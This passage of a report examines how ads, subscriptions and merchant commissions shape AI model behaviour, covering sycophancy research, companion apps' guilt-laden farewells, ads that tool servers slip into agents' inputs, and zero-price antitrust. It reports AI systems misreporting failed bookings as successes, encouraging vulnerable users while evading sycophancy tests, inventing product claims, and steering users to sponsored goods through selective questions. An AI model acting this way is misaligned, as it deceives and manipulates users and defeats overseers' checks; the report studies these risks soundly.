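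In another of the experiments, 801 people read advice about an imagined conflict. The researchers told some that a person had written it and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less, but sycophantic advice swayed them equally under either label. A free user who is wary of an assistant may therefore still be open to its flattery. In the focus groups of *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), participants who recognised overt sycophancy still felt drawn to it.

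Users in the trial liked HH, but many people complained about it after release. Those who complained may have been an outspoken minority. Some may also have enjoyed the praise until they noticed that everyone was getting it.

Larger collections of human ratings show a weaker preference for agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) examines three sets of ratings that developers can use to train models. An automated grader judged which answers agreed more with the user and whether the user was right. In data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two answers, the preferred answer was more agreeable 28% of the time, less agreeable 20% of the time and equally agreeable otherwise. In Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries, the difference was only 1.5 percentage points.

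Much of the preference for agreement was in cases where agreement was appropriate. But when users made an invalid claim about morality or relationships, the more agreeable answer had a 23-point advantage in Chatbot Arena and a 2-point disadvantage in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters were ordinary users picking the answer they liked, so they more closely resemble the people who click thumbs up or down in ChatGPT.

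These results are evidence against the claim that people always reward flattery. They don't rule out the explanation for HH, because strong training can amplify even a weak preference. They also suggest that a company can reduce the problem by choosing its raters and examples carefully. This is harder with thumbs data, which comes from whichever users choose to click.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that personal data can also make models more sycophantic. When they put a profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. OpenAI had noticed that ChatGPT's memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. The information people give in exchange for a free service may therefore make its advice less honest.

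### Models trained to please an audience

The GPT-4o update confirmed a danger that researchers had already shown in simulations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model had to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Simulated users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. An agent has more chances to do this than a chatbot that only gives advice, and its user often can't see what it did.

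In another task, simulated users discussed temptations such as drug use with a chatbot therapist. Only 2% of them rewarded the model for encouraging them. During training, the model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy found no difference between the trained model and the original, which suggests that OpenAI's plan to catch the problem with better tests may not work.

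The remedies sometimes backfired. When Williams and colleagues used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded but started discouraging people from travelling. The researchers deliberately made the simulated users easy to exploit and acknowledged that some of the situations were unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows what training on such bad feedback can produce, but not how common such feedback is among real users.

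In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) later trained two open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, to beat competitors at writing sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each topic, 20 simulated people with different personalities compared two messages and chose one. The researchers trained each model on the winning messages and, in the version shown in the table, on the audience's reasons as well. "Extra wins" is how far the trained model's win rate against the original exceeded 50%.

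| Task | Model | Extra wins (points) | Harm measured | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | False product claims | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | False product claims | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
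| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

After training, for example, a model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not give the material. The false claims came from training the models on whatever the audience preferred, even though nobody had rewarded false claims and the instructions told the models to be truthful.

The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is the increase from 1.7% to 4.8% in the table. Most messages were still acceptable, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading while winning hardly any more customers, so the harm did not always come with better sales. When El and Zou showed real people 925 pairs of Llama's product descriptions, people chose the trained model's version 56% of the time, which suggests that the simulated audience was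 a reasonable guide to human tastes.

In practice, a seller or a political campaign would pay for this kind of training. The training would need an audience to please, but the product wouldn't have to be free.

### What happens when users say goodbye

Companion apps, which offer artificial friends and partners, depend on engagement more openly than ChatGPT does. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six of these apps responded when a user tried to leave. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. The researchers did this 200 times for each app and counted the responses that used emotional pressure, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something.

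| App | Carried ads | Sold paid extras | Manipulative farewells |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PolyBuzz | Yes | Yes | 59% |
| Talkie | Yes | Yes | 57% |
| Replika | No | Yes | 31% |
| Character.ai | No | Yes | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | No | 0% |

This is the closest thing to a published comparison of engagement tactics by business model. The three apps with ads averaged 43%, and the two that sold extras without ads averaged 29%. But Chai had ads and the lowest rate of the five commercial apps, and five apps are far too few to separate the effect of ads from that of other differences. Flourish differs from those five in several ways. It is a wellness app, it sold no extras, and its owner is a public benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to consider a social purpose. Its result shows that companions don't have to behave like this, but not which of these differences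 matters.

De Freitas and colleagues also tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 American adults talk to a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People who got a polite farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average. People whose companion said it had one more thing to say before they left stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages, compared with 0.2 after the polite farewell. This tactic worked just as well after a five-minute conversation in a follow-up with 1,160 people.

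Curiosity explained the extra time when the companion hinted that it had more to say, and anger explained some of the extra messages after more aggressive farewells. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time. In 75% of the conversations that the researchers read, the person said again that they wanted to leave. A company that measured only time or messages would have counted these conversations as successes.

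Users do punish some of these tactics. Another 1,137 people each read one farewell and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to stop using the app.

| Farewell | Likelihood of leaving the app |
| --- | --- |
| Neutral | 46 |
| "One more thing" before the user goes | 43 |
| Companion says that it needs the user | 70 |
| Companion pretends to hold the user back | 74 |

Competition may therefore discourage the crudest manipulation but not the kind that kept people engaged longest. People were reacting to an imaginary app, though, and someone who saw the same trick every evening might tire of it.

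### How much is due to the price of zero?

Sycophancy does not seem to require a price of zero. Seven of the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested were open-weight, and their developers earn nothing when someone else runs them, so a wish to keep those users online can't explain the models' sycophancy. The more likely cause is training on what people approve of, which companies do whether or not they charge.

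Subscribers also like an agreeable assistant. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o and said they felt they had lost a friend. Paying users were among those who asked for GPT-4o's return. They may have missed its style or familiarity more than its flattery, but a company that wants them to renew has a reason to give them what they ask for.

The business models differ in how much an extra hour of use is worth to the provider. Suppose an hour of conversation costs the provider $0.30 in computing. One user pays $20 a month, and the other pays nothing but brings in $0.50 an hour from ads. The table shows the monthly profit from each.

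| User | Profit at 10 hours a month | Profit at 20 hours a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subscriber | $17 | $14 |
| Ad-funded user | $2 | $4 |

The provider gains when an ad-funded user stays longer but loses when a subscriber does. It therefore has a reason to use tricks that delay a goodbye on ad-funded users, but not on subscribers unless the tricks also make them more likely to renew.

Flattery might do that. If 10% of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays for 10 months and brings in $170 at 10 hours a month. If flattery doubles their use but cuts cancellations to 8%, they stay for 12.5 months and bring in $175. If it cuts cancellations only to 9%, they bring in about $156. A subscription gives the provider a reason to make people feel good about the service, while advertising also gives it a reason to keep them talking.

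This contrast is currently weaker for ChatGPT. Its ad revenue in August was eight cents per user per month, and at that rate an extra hour with a free user may well cost more than it earns. A long emotional conversation also earns little directly, because ads aren't shown alongside sensitive topics, but it may still build a habit that brings the user back with questions that can carry ads, such as which mattress to buy. A free user who talks more is also more likely to reach a usage limit and pay for an upgrade.

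Advertising can also reduce use. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) compared free, ad-supported and subscription services and found that intrusive ads annoyed people and made them engage less. Formal models of ad-funded design include this effect. An ad-funded provider might use flattery to make up for the annoyance, although no study appears to have tested this.

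The price of zero probably mattered more to the GPT-4o case through growth, because a company with few paying customers can show investors its daily visits as evidence that its free users may be worth money later. A free service also collects an enormous number of ratings without paying for them. OpenAI has not said how many of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came from subscribers, but most came from people who paid nothing, unless subscribers clicked far more often than everyone else.

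None of this shows that free users reward flattery more than subscribers do. OpenAI could check by comparing the two groups' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers that correct the user. Outsiders could send the same bad business proposals to ChatGPT's free plan with ads, its free option without ads and its paid plans, and count how often each praises them. Comparing the two free versions would show whether ads make a difference when the price stays at zero. But if all the plans run the same model, the test could miss any effect free users had on its training.

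### What companies say they measure

OpenAI's promise not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT would rule out rewarding a model for delaying goodbyes. OpenAI could still choose a model because people return to it every day, as it did with HH, since people can visit daily without spending much time there.

OpenAI still set usage targets after the rollback. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Customers could by then choose a friendlier personality for ChatGPT.

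Because Claude has no ads, longer conversations don't earn Anthropic ad revenue. But Anthropic still needs subscribers to renew, so the lack of ads is not evidence that Claude flatters people less.

OpenAI also said in April 2025 that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A company could do this by asking people a month later whether an answer had helped. That might work well for the cafe, because the owner would have seen the sales figures by then. It would work less well for the conflicts Cheng and colleagues studied, because someone who never apologised to a friend and is still sure of having been right might still give the chatbot a thumbs-up.

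## Agents paid by merchants and advertisers

An AI shopping agent can earn money without prolonging conversations with users. A merchant can pay the agent's provider a commission on each sale, or pay for a prominent place in the results the agent reads. Ads can also reach an agent through outside software it uses, in which case the software's owner gets the money and the agent's provider may not know about the ads. In all these arrangements, the user pays only for the goods.

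Commissions suit agents better than ordinary ads do. Jeff Hancock of Stanford University argued in Michigan Public's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026) that a good personal assistant would work in the background, so its user would spend less time looking at a screen. The user would then see fewer ads, but the provider could still earn commissions on sales made through the agent.

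Some shopping products both advise and act. Amazon's Alexa for Shopping recommends and compares products, and can also fill a cart and make routine purchases, according to *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026).

### What merchants pay

OpenAI tried charging merchants commissions but has stopped for now. In September 2025 it launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT (Fortune, 2025). Users paid nothing for the service, and merchants paid a small fee on each completed purchase, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s ‘Instant Checkout’ Lets Users Shop Via ChatGPT*.

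OpenAI promised that the fee would not affect which products ChatGPT showed. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they had enabled Instant Checkout, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by Mass Market Retailers. OpenAI said this improved the user's experience, and buying without leaving the chat is convenient. Still, this ranking factor gave merchants who had agreed to pay the fee an advantage over those who hadn't.

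The fee for merchants using Shopify, which runs online shops, was due to be 4% from January 26, 2026, compared with the 15% Amazon typically charges its sellers, according to Marketplace Pulse's *ChatGPT's 4% Fee Confirms Marketplace Economics*. By March, OpenAI had moved away from Instant Checkout and redesigned ChatGPT's tools for finding and comparing products, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026) reports that OpenAI now offers companies a hub for managing their profiles in ChatGPT.

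On November 13, 2026, OpenAI tried again with a wallet that lets its agents, including Dots, pay in online shops. The wallet is initially available only to American subscribers on the Pro plan (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). OpenAI is not taking a cut of these purchases at first, according to a CNBC report cited in Owen's *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue* (2026), but it could add one later.

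| Arrangement | What merchants or advertisers pay | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instant Checkout in ChatGPT | 4% of each sale, for Shopify merchants | Discontinued |
| ChatGPT Wallet | Nothing to OpenAI at first | US Pro subscribers only |
| ChatGPT ads | A price per view or click | Free and Go plans |
| Amazon's marketplace | Typically 15% of each sale | Continuing |

Amazon earns money from sales that its own assistant arranges. OpenAI also opened ChatGPT's ads to Amazon's advertisers in September, according to Hale (2026), in *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal*. Google sells ads in AI Mode, while Perplexity has stopped selling them.

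### Ads that only the agent sees

An agent usually calls outside software to search for hotels or check a price. Many agents do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to tools. A program called a tool server offers the tools and describes what each one does and what information it needs. The agent's model selects a tool and fills in the details, such as a city and dates. The server sends back text, which the agent adds to the model's input before the model generates an answer. If that text includes a paid listing, the user will learn about the payment only if the model's answer includes that information.

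*Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) looked for servers that return advertising. The researchers gathered addresses from ad networks, software registries, directories of MCP servers, public records of web security certificates and settings files on GitHub. In November 2026 they contacted 332,130 addresses, of which 101,363 answered and listed what they offered. They then queried tools that only look things up, avoiding any that might expose private data or bill an advertiser. They searched the replies for signs of advertising, such as commission-tracking codes, and used language models to confirm the ads.

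Evidence of advertising appeared on 579 servers, or 0.57% of those that answered. Of these, 226 returned ads in their replies, and the others only mentioned sponsored or affiliate content in their descriptions. Among 122,656 downloadable tool packages, 52 added ads.

These are minimum figures. The researchers sampled the servers they hadn't fully checked and estimated that about 496 servers return ads, more than twice the confirmed number. They also could not test 159,724 servers that required a login. A count of servers doesn't measure how many ads agents read, because agents could read more ads from one popular shopping server than from thousands that nobody uses.

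Operators had inserted the ads on about half of the 226 servers. On most of the others, the researchers could not tell who had inserted them. They identified 173 ad networks aimed at AI agents and chat apps, but only 10 servers mentioned one in their descriptions.

Most of the operators' ads were affiliate links, which contain a code that earns the operator a commission on a sale. A server might have returned the same product without the code, so an affiliate link doesn't prove that money changed the results. Operators added paid products of their own on only nine servers, where the payment could more easily have changed what the agent saw.

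The ads depended on what the user seemed to want. When the researchers repeated a question, the two sets of ads had an overlap score of 0.94, where 1 means identical. Changing only the purpose of the question, for example by asking where to buy something online, lowered the score by 0.40 on average.

The servers gave agents little help in recognising these ads.

| Information supplied with the ad | Share of 6,499 ads |
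| --- | --- |
| Name of the advertiser | 30.0% |
| Commercial relationship | 28.7% |
| Explicit "sponsored" label | 9.3% |
| Separation from unpaid results | 6.5% |
| Reason for showing this ad | 5.5% |
| None of these | 42.2% |

About 65% of the links also hid their destinations, usually behind an address belonging to the operator. An agent would have to open such a link to find out which shop it was recommending. EasyList, a list that web browsers use to block ads, matched only 4.5% of the links.

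### How agents respond to ads

Pouryousef and colleagues studied the exchange only up to the server's reply, so they did not measure whether agents followed the ads or passed the labels on to users. Experiments with simulated shops give some idea of how agents behave.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, had AI agents choose products from mock shopping pages, varying each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and badges. A "Sponsored" badge made agents less likely to choose a product, while a platform endorsement made them more likely to. All the models chose products in the top row more often. According to Columbia Business School, GPT-4.1 favoured the left column, Claude Sonnet 4 the centre and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right.

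Sellers who pay for advertising usually get a better position along with the label, so the penalty for the badge may not protect users. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested the label and the position together by putting sponsored products near the top of the search results. GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product every time without sponsored placement and 63.3% of the time with it. When the researchers moved one worse product into a sponsored slot, its sales rose from 0 to 48 in 60 attempts, even though the model could read the label on every purchase.

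The tested version of GPT-5.6 Sol was marked "low", presumably for low reasoning effort, which may have made it easier to sway. Wadi and Ma (2026) found in *Does Rank Still Matter?* that a product's position affected agents' final choices mainly when the models reasoned less. Longer reasoning costs more, so a provider that saves money by limiting it for free users could leave them more exposed to paid placement than subscribers, even if merchants pay the provider nothing.

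Sellers can also influence agents through the wording of a product page. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measured how much more an agent would pay for headphones because of a promotional cue. For an appeal to authority, the increase was 19.8% of the price with GPT-4o, 8.4% with GPT-4o mini and 1.6% with Claude Sonnet. In a simulation by Affonso (2026), platforms that controlled the rankings and sellers that controlled the descriptions each learned to exploit the agents' biases. Consumers lost more than twice as much as they would have if the two strategies had worked independently.

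Agents may also behave differently depending on whom they work for. In another paper, from September 2026, Wadi and Ma changed the role that an agent's instructions gave it. According to Pouryousef and colleagues, the agent penalized a "Sponsored" label less when its instructions said it worked for a booking platform. This suggests that a company could produce part of the bias seen in the flight experiments just by telling an agent whom it serves.

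Agents can make poor choices even when nobody pays them to. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) found that most models preferred hotels listed on Booking.com and many avoided Expedia, even when both sites' hotels met the user's requirements. When the preferred site had the worse option, agents still chose that option about two-thirds of the time. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) found that agents with access to personal material could drift from the user's interests despite instructions to serve them. So if an agent keeps booking through the same site, that doesn't prove the site is paying for it.

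### How a small commission changes a choice

Suppose a user wants headphones. Pair A costs $100 and pays the agent's provider a 2% commission. Pair B costs $104 and pays nothing, but it suits the user better, and the difference is worth $4.20 to them. B is therefore the better buy by 20 cents. Now suppose the agent gives some weight, w, to the commission:

score = value to user − price + w × commission

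The commission on A is $2, so A wins when 2w is more than $0.20, or w is above 0.1. The provider only has to value a dollar of its own income at slightly more than ten cents of the user's money. The better B is, the higher w has to be for A to win.

| Extra value of B to the user | User's loss if the agent buys A | Weight above which the agent buys A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $4.10 | $0.10 | 0.05 |
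| $4.20 | $0.20 | 0.10 |
| $5.00 | $1.00 | 0.50 |
| $6.00 | $2.00 | 1.00 |

A small weight therefore changes only close decisions. With a weight of 0.1 and a $2 commission, the user can lose at most 20 cents on a purchase. At Amazon's typical 15%, the commission would be $15 and the user could lose at most $1.50. These are small sums for one user, but the provider collects the whole commission each time and may handle millions of purchases.

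A company could end up with an agent that favours commissions without any engineer writing w into the software, if it tests several versions and releases the one that earns the most. OpenAI ended up with a flattering model in much the same way, by releasing the version that users returned to.

The user sees only that the agent bought pair A, perhaps with an accurate note that it met every requirement and cost $4 less than pair B. An honest agent that mistakenly valued B's advantages at $3.90 instead of $4.20 would have bought the same headphones and written the same note.

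ChatGPT Wallet requires a security check, such as a face scan, for every purchase, according to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026). This stops an agent from spending money without permission. But a user who sees only the chosen product has nothing to compare it with when approving the purchase.

Even the full conversation may not reveal the bias. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) shows that an assistant can steer people through the questions it asks. In one example, the sponsored headphones are more comfortable, a rival pair is better in another respect, and both have the same battery life. The assistant asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more. A user who cares most about comfort answers "comfort", and so does a user who cares most about the rival's advantage, because neither cares much about battery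 life. The assistant then recommends the sponsored pair to both users, in identical conversations.

Li tested this in 40 artificial cases in which the model making the recommendation did not know who the sponsor was. It chose the sponsored product 40% of the time after neutral questions and 70% after questions designed to leave out the rival's strength. A milder instruction, which mentioned that the platform would benefit but asked the model to remain helpful, had no effect. Li had to explicitly request the harmful questions and did not test any real service, so the experiment only warns of what auditors could miss.

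A better test compares many decisions with and without the commission. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) does this for simulated travel agents. A model plays the traveller and considers the same trip twice, once after a message from an agent that knows about commissions and once after a bare factual description. Across 143 pairs, one model accepted 11 more trips after the commission-aware message, a difference of 7.7 percentage points, and another model accepted five more. Liu deliberately chose trips that the travellers were close to accepting or refusing, so the effect would be smaller over all trips. The factual description also contained no sales language, so ordinary enthusiasm could explain some of the gap. Comparing two equally enthusiastic agents, only one of which earns commission, would separate these effects.

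### A legal duty of loyalty

Some lawyers and campaigners want the law to require agents to put their users first. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) applies the economic theory of principals and agents to the problem. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* argues for a fiduciary duty, like the one trustees owe to the people whose money they manage. In the headphone example, a strict duty of loyalty would require w to be zero.

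AI companies might reply that nobody understands these models well enough to guarantee their loyalty. The Capitol Forum article argues that if a company can't make its agent act in good faith, that is a reason not to release it. That standard would be very demanding if it covered every unexplained bias, such as the preference for Booking.com. A narrower rule could forbid providers from taking payments that influence the agent and from training or instructing it to favour whoever pays.

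A narrower duty would also be easier to enforce. The user can't see w, but a court can demand the provider's contracts, its instructions to the model and the measurements it used to choose between versions. Those records would be much better evidence of the provider's motives than one disappointing purchase.

*AI Agents are not ready* raises the harder problem that, under the law, an agency relationship normally has one principal and one agent, whereas model trainers, hosting companies, app developers and tool providers all shape what an AI agent does. With the servers that Pouryousef and colleagues found, for example, the operator earns the commission and the agent's provider may earn nothing. A duty that covered only the provider's own income would miss these payments, so the law would also have to make the provider take reasonable care over the tools its agent uses.

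### Disclosing the payments

A less demanding rule would let companies take commissions if they told the user. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI says there is currently no requirement or standard method for disclosing such conflicts of interest (Stanford HAI, 2026). In a report for the Open Markets Institute, described in *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, Sally Hubbard argues that policymakers must ensure either that agents work for their users or that users understand when they don't.

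Pouryousef and colleagues propose that tool servers attach a standard note to every ad, giving the advertiser, the reason for showing the ad, the commercial relationship and the link's real destination. The user's app could then display the note next to the product, even if the model's answer omitted this information. The note's accuracy would still depend on the server operator's honesty, though apps could catch some dishonest operators by checking links for commission codes.

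Labels did little to protect people from a persuasive chatbot in the book experiment. They may work better on agents, since Allouah and colleagues found that agents avoid products marked "Sponsored". But operators who label sponsored products would then lose sales to those who don't, so a voluntary labeling standard would probably fail unless apps refused to connect to servers that broke it.

Disclosure would also be more useful if it included the amount. "We may earn a commission" could apply to almost any purchase. If the agent disclosed that it earns $2 on pair A and nothing on pair B, the user would have a reason to look at pair B.

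### Agents that users pay for

A provider would not need merchants' money if users paid the full cost of its agent. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults what they would pay for an agent to do tasks ranging from booking travel to managing money. Each person judged nine tasks. The median answer was $10 for a single use or $5 a month, and about 30% of the answers were zero.

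| Task area | Median monthly payment | Desire to automate, from 0 to 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work | $8.99 | 1.96 |
| Communication | $5.00 | 2.37 |
| Personal finance | $5.00 | 2.07 |
| Travel | $3.00 | 2.40 |
| Mental health | $2.00 | 1.51 |

People wanted to hand travel over to an agent more than any other task, but they offered to pay less for it than for almost any other. Travel companies are also used to paying commissions, so merchants seem especially likely to fund booking agents.

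At Instant Checkout's 4% commission, a user who bought $125 worth of goods a month through an agent would earn the provider $5, as much as the median respondent offered to pay. At 15%, about $33 of purchases would be enough. A provider could earn this from people who would never subscribe, which makes it hard for an agent without commissions to compete on price.

The survey is probably only a rough guide to what people would pay. Respondents priced each task separately, so they might pay more than $5 for one agent that does many of them. But they didn't have to spend any money, and more than half of them used AI models at least daily. In February 2026, only about 3% of American households were paying for AI, according to Bank of America Institute figures reported by Michigan Public.

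Wheeler and colleagues also asked how people would want an agent to do each task. People explicitly asked for a chance to review, approve or overrule its work in only 8.8% of the answers, and they asked for sources, reasoning or proof in 3.3%. The researchers didn't mention oversight in the question, and some people may have taken it for granted. Even so, checking the agent's work does not seem to be the first thing people think of when they imagine delegating a task.

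OpenAI may not offer its most capable agents for free. In the NPR story published by Michigan Public, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said there would probably always be a free ChatGPT, but he did not promise a free version of its eventual successor. That successor would probably be an agent that acts as a personal assistant, and it might cost too much to run for free. OpenAI could then use commissions to reach everyone who can't afford the subscription.

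Charging users doesn't by itself remove the conflict. ChatGPT's Go subscribers pay and still see ads, and OpenAI could later charge merchants for purchases made by its $200-a-month customers. A subscription protects the user from biased purchases only if the provider also gives up merchants' money or can't let that money affect the agent's choices. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) proposes agents that users control, which could run on the users' own hardware. Users would then have to pay for the hardware, and the agents could still pick up ads from the tools they called.

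### When commissions work well

Commissions have long paid for useful services such as OpenTable, and price comparison sites have helped people find cheaper flights and insurance. *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, objects that the researchers who ran the flight experiments had told the models which airlines to favour. It argues that the results therefore showed models following instructions, and were not evidence that ChatGPT or Gemini steers real travellers. It also points out that the cheapest flight isn't always the best.

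This is a fair criticism of any claim that commissions already bias today's agents. The incentive remains, but it is weaker under some arrangements than others. A 2% commission on both pairs of headphones would be $2.00 on pair A and $2.08 on pair B, and the agent would buy B whatever the value of w. A uniform rate still slightly favours expensive products, but it no longer matters which seller pays. The danger comes mainly from rates that differ between sellers, especially when sellers can raise their rate to win more recommendations.

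It also helps if customers can see the options they are turning down. A diner on OpenTable chooses the restaurant, and someone using a comparison site can skip the first result. Liu makes a similar point about travel sites, where people can give less weight to a sponsored hotel in a list of ten. They can't do this when an agent gives them a single sentence of advice.

Someone also has to check whether commissions change what agents choose. The US Federal Trade Commission's complaint against LendEDU concerned payments that customers could not have discovered by reading the rankings. In European financial markets, the MiFID II rules require firms to seek the best result when they trade for a client. Liu considers this the closest precedent for a rule that requires measurement. A similar rule for shopping agents could require providers to compare their agents' choices with and without commissions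 and publish the difference.

The agent's bias should also be weighed against the mistakes people make when they shop alone. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* assumes that shoppers comparing products give too much weight to whatever stands out. If a user would have lost $3 by choosing badly, an agent whose bias costs them 20 cents still leaves them $2.80 better off.

People could use one agent to check another. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes research that contrasts agents supplied by a shopping platform, which are convenient but belong to the platform, with agents that customers bring themselves. A customer's own agent could look up the headphones on several sites and find that pair B was the better buy. But it can only compare shops that let it in, and Amazon has been blocking outside agents, according to Owen.

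## Antitrust when the price is zero

Amazon's decision to block outside shopping agents also raises an antitrust concern. If a few companies decide where agents can shop and which assistant people see first, users have fewer alternatives when their assistant gets worse. Courts have traditionally looked for this kind of harm in higher prices, which users of a free assistant don't pay.

### Five percent of nothing

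Antitrust cases often start by defining a market, because a company's market share means little until the court knows which products to count. The usual method is to imagine one company that controls every product in a proposed market, such as all the butter in a country, and ask whether it could make more money by raising prices a little, usually 5%, for a lasting period. If so, butter is a market. If too many shoppers would switch to margarine, the court adds margarine and repeats the test.

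A 5% increase on a price of zero is still zero, as Newman points out. Imagining a small fee instead doesn't solve the problem. In 2007 a federal court in California rejected a proposed market for a file-sharing service because its users might have left over "even the most nominal of fees". Newman replies that no fee is small in proportion to zero. Because of the zero-price effect, a fee of any size can drive people to a poor substitute that is free. If search engines charged a penny, people might start typing in web addresses, but that wouldn't show that the option of typing addresses keeps search engines from getting worse.

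Courts could easily define the market for AI assistants too broadly by considering how users would respond to a fee. If every assistant charged a dollar a month, many casual users would go back to ordinary search. Search and assistants would then seem to belong to one market, even if few people would switch between them while both were free.

### Minutes instead of money

Newman proposes measuring what users give up in place of money. Some courts have accepted attention or personal information as payment under contract law, and Newman argues that antitrust law should treat both as costs.

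Radio is an example of the harm this could reveal. After Congress relaxed the limits on owning American stations in 1996, companies bought many of their competitors. Research cited by Newman found that stations carried more advertising as their owners grew, especially at times of day when listeners had few alternatives. The Justice Department reviewed hundreds of these deals but never analysed whether listeners would be worse off.

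An antitrust authority could replace the 5% price rise with a 5% rise in advertising. Suppose one company controls every free music station in a city, and the stations carry 12 minutes of ads an hour. A 5% increase would add 36 seconds an hour. If advertisers pay the same for each minute that someone hears, whether the increase raises the company's revenue depends on how many people stop listening.

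| Fall in listening | Hours of listening | Minutes of ads heard | Change in ad income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the increase | 1,000,000 | 12,000,000 | |
| 3% | 970,000 | 12,222,000 | +1.9% |
| 6% | 940,000 | 11,844,000 | −1.3% |

The company gains as long as listening falls by less than about 4.8%. If listening would fall by 3%, free music stations are a market of their own. If it would fall by 6%, the authority adds the closest alternative, perhaps free streaming services, and repeats the calculation.

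AI assistants differ from radio because each extra hour of use costs the provider money. In the earlier example, an hour of conversation brought in $0.50 from ads and cost $0.30 in computing. A 5% increase in ad income would raise the profit on each hour from 20 cents to 22.5 cents, so a provider could lose up to 11% of its use before its total profit fell. The same reaction from users could therefore imply a narrower market for assistants than for radio.

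This test also fails when a service has no ads, because 5% of zero advertising is zero. An authority could not have applied it to ChatGPT before February 2026 and could not apply it to Claude today.

Another option is to imagine a small fall in quality. China's Supreme People's Court supported this approach in a case about Tencent's free messaging service. Newman warns that the test works badly when lowering quality saves the company little money. For example, an online radio station saves very little by streaming at lower sound quality, so even a monopolist might not do it. The test suits AI better because a provider saves computing on every answer if it uses a smaller model or less reasoning.

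A 5% drop in quality is still hard to define. If a model that gets 95 of every 100 answers right starts getting 90 right, its accuracy has fallen by about 5%, but its users get twice as many wrong answers.

Authorities could also imagine a provider collecting more data, but some data is more sensitive than other data. A company that stops asking for Social Security numbers and starts asking for favourite films and foods collects more facts but probably burdens people less. Extra data can also improve a service. Newman would therefore ask whether a monopolist could collect more data without improving the product.

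### Competing for attention

The economist David Evans and the law professor Tim Wu both treat attention as something companies compete for, but they reach different conclusions. In *Attention Rivalry Among Online Platforms* (2013), Evans argued that online companies compete for people's limited time, whatever services they offer. When the image-sharing site Pinterest became popular, for example, its users had to spend more time online or less time on other sites. If Evans is right, even a company with most of the users in one category may face strong competition from very different services.

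Newman objects that car dealers, restaurants and cinemas also compete for the same money, but nobody puts them all in one market. Whether products belong in the same market depends on how closely one can replace another. Someone who wants a contract checked can't use a comedy series instead, even if both would fill the same hour.

*Blind Spot* (Wu, 2019) describes companies such as Facebook and Google as "attention brokers", which attract people with free services and resell their attention to advertisers. Wu argued that regulators missed this when they approved Facebook's purchase of Instagram in 2012. Instagram had no advertising revenue, so it didn't look like much of a competitor for advertisers, but it already competed with Facebook for people's time. Wu proposed a version of the market test based on a lasting increase in advertising.

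Wu wanted regulators to notice harmful mergers they would otherwise miss, but treating companies as competitors for people's time can also help a large company defend itself. Meta later argued successfully that Facebook and Instagram compete with TikTok and YouTube. An AI company could similarly argue that its assistant competes with search engines, social media and anything else people do on their phones.

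### Three objections

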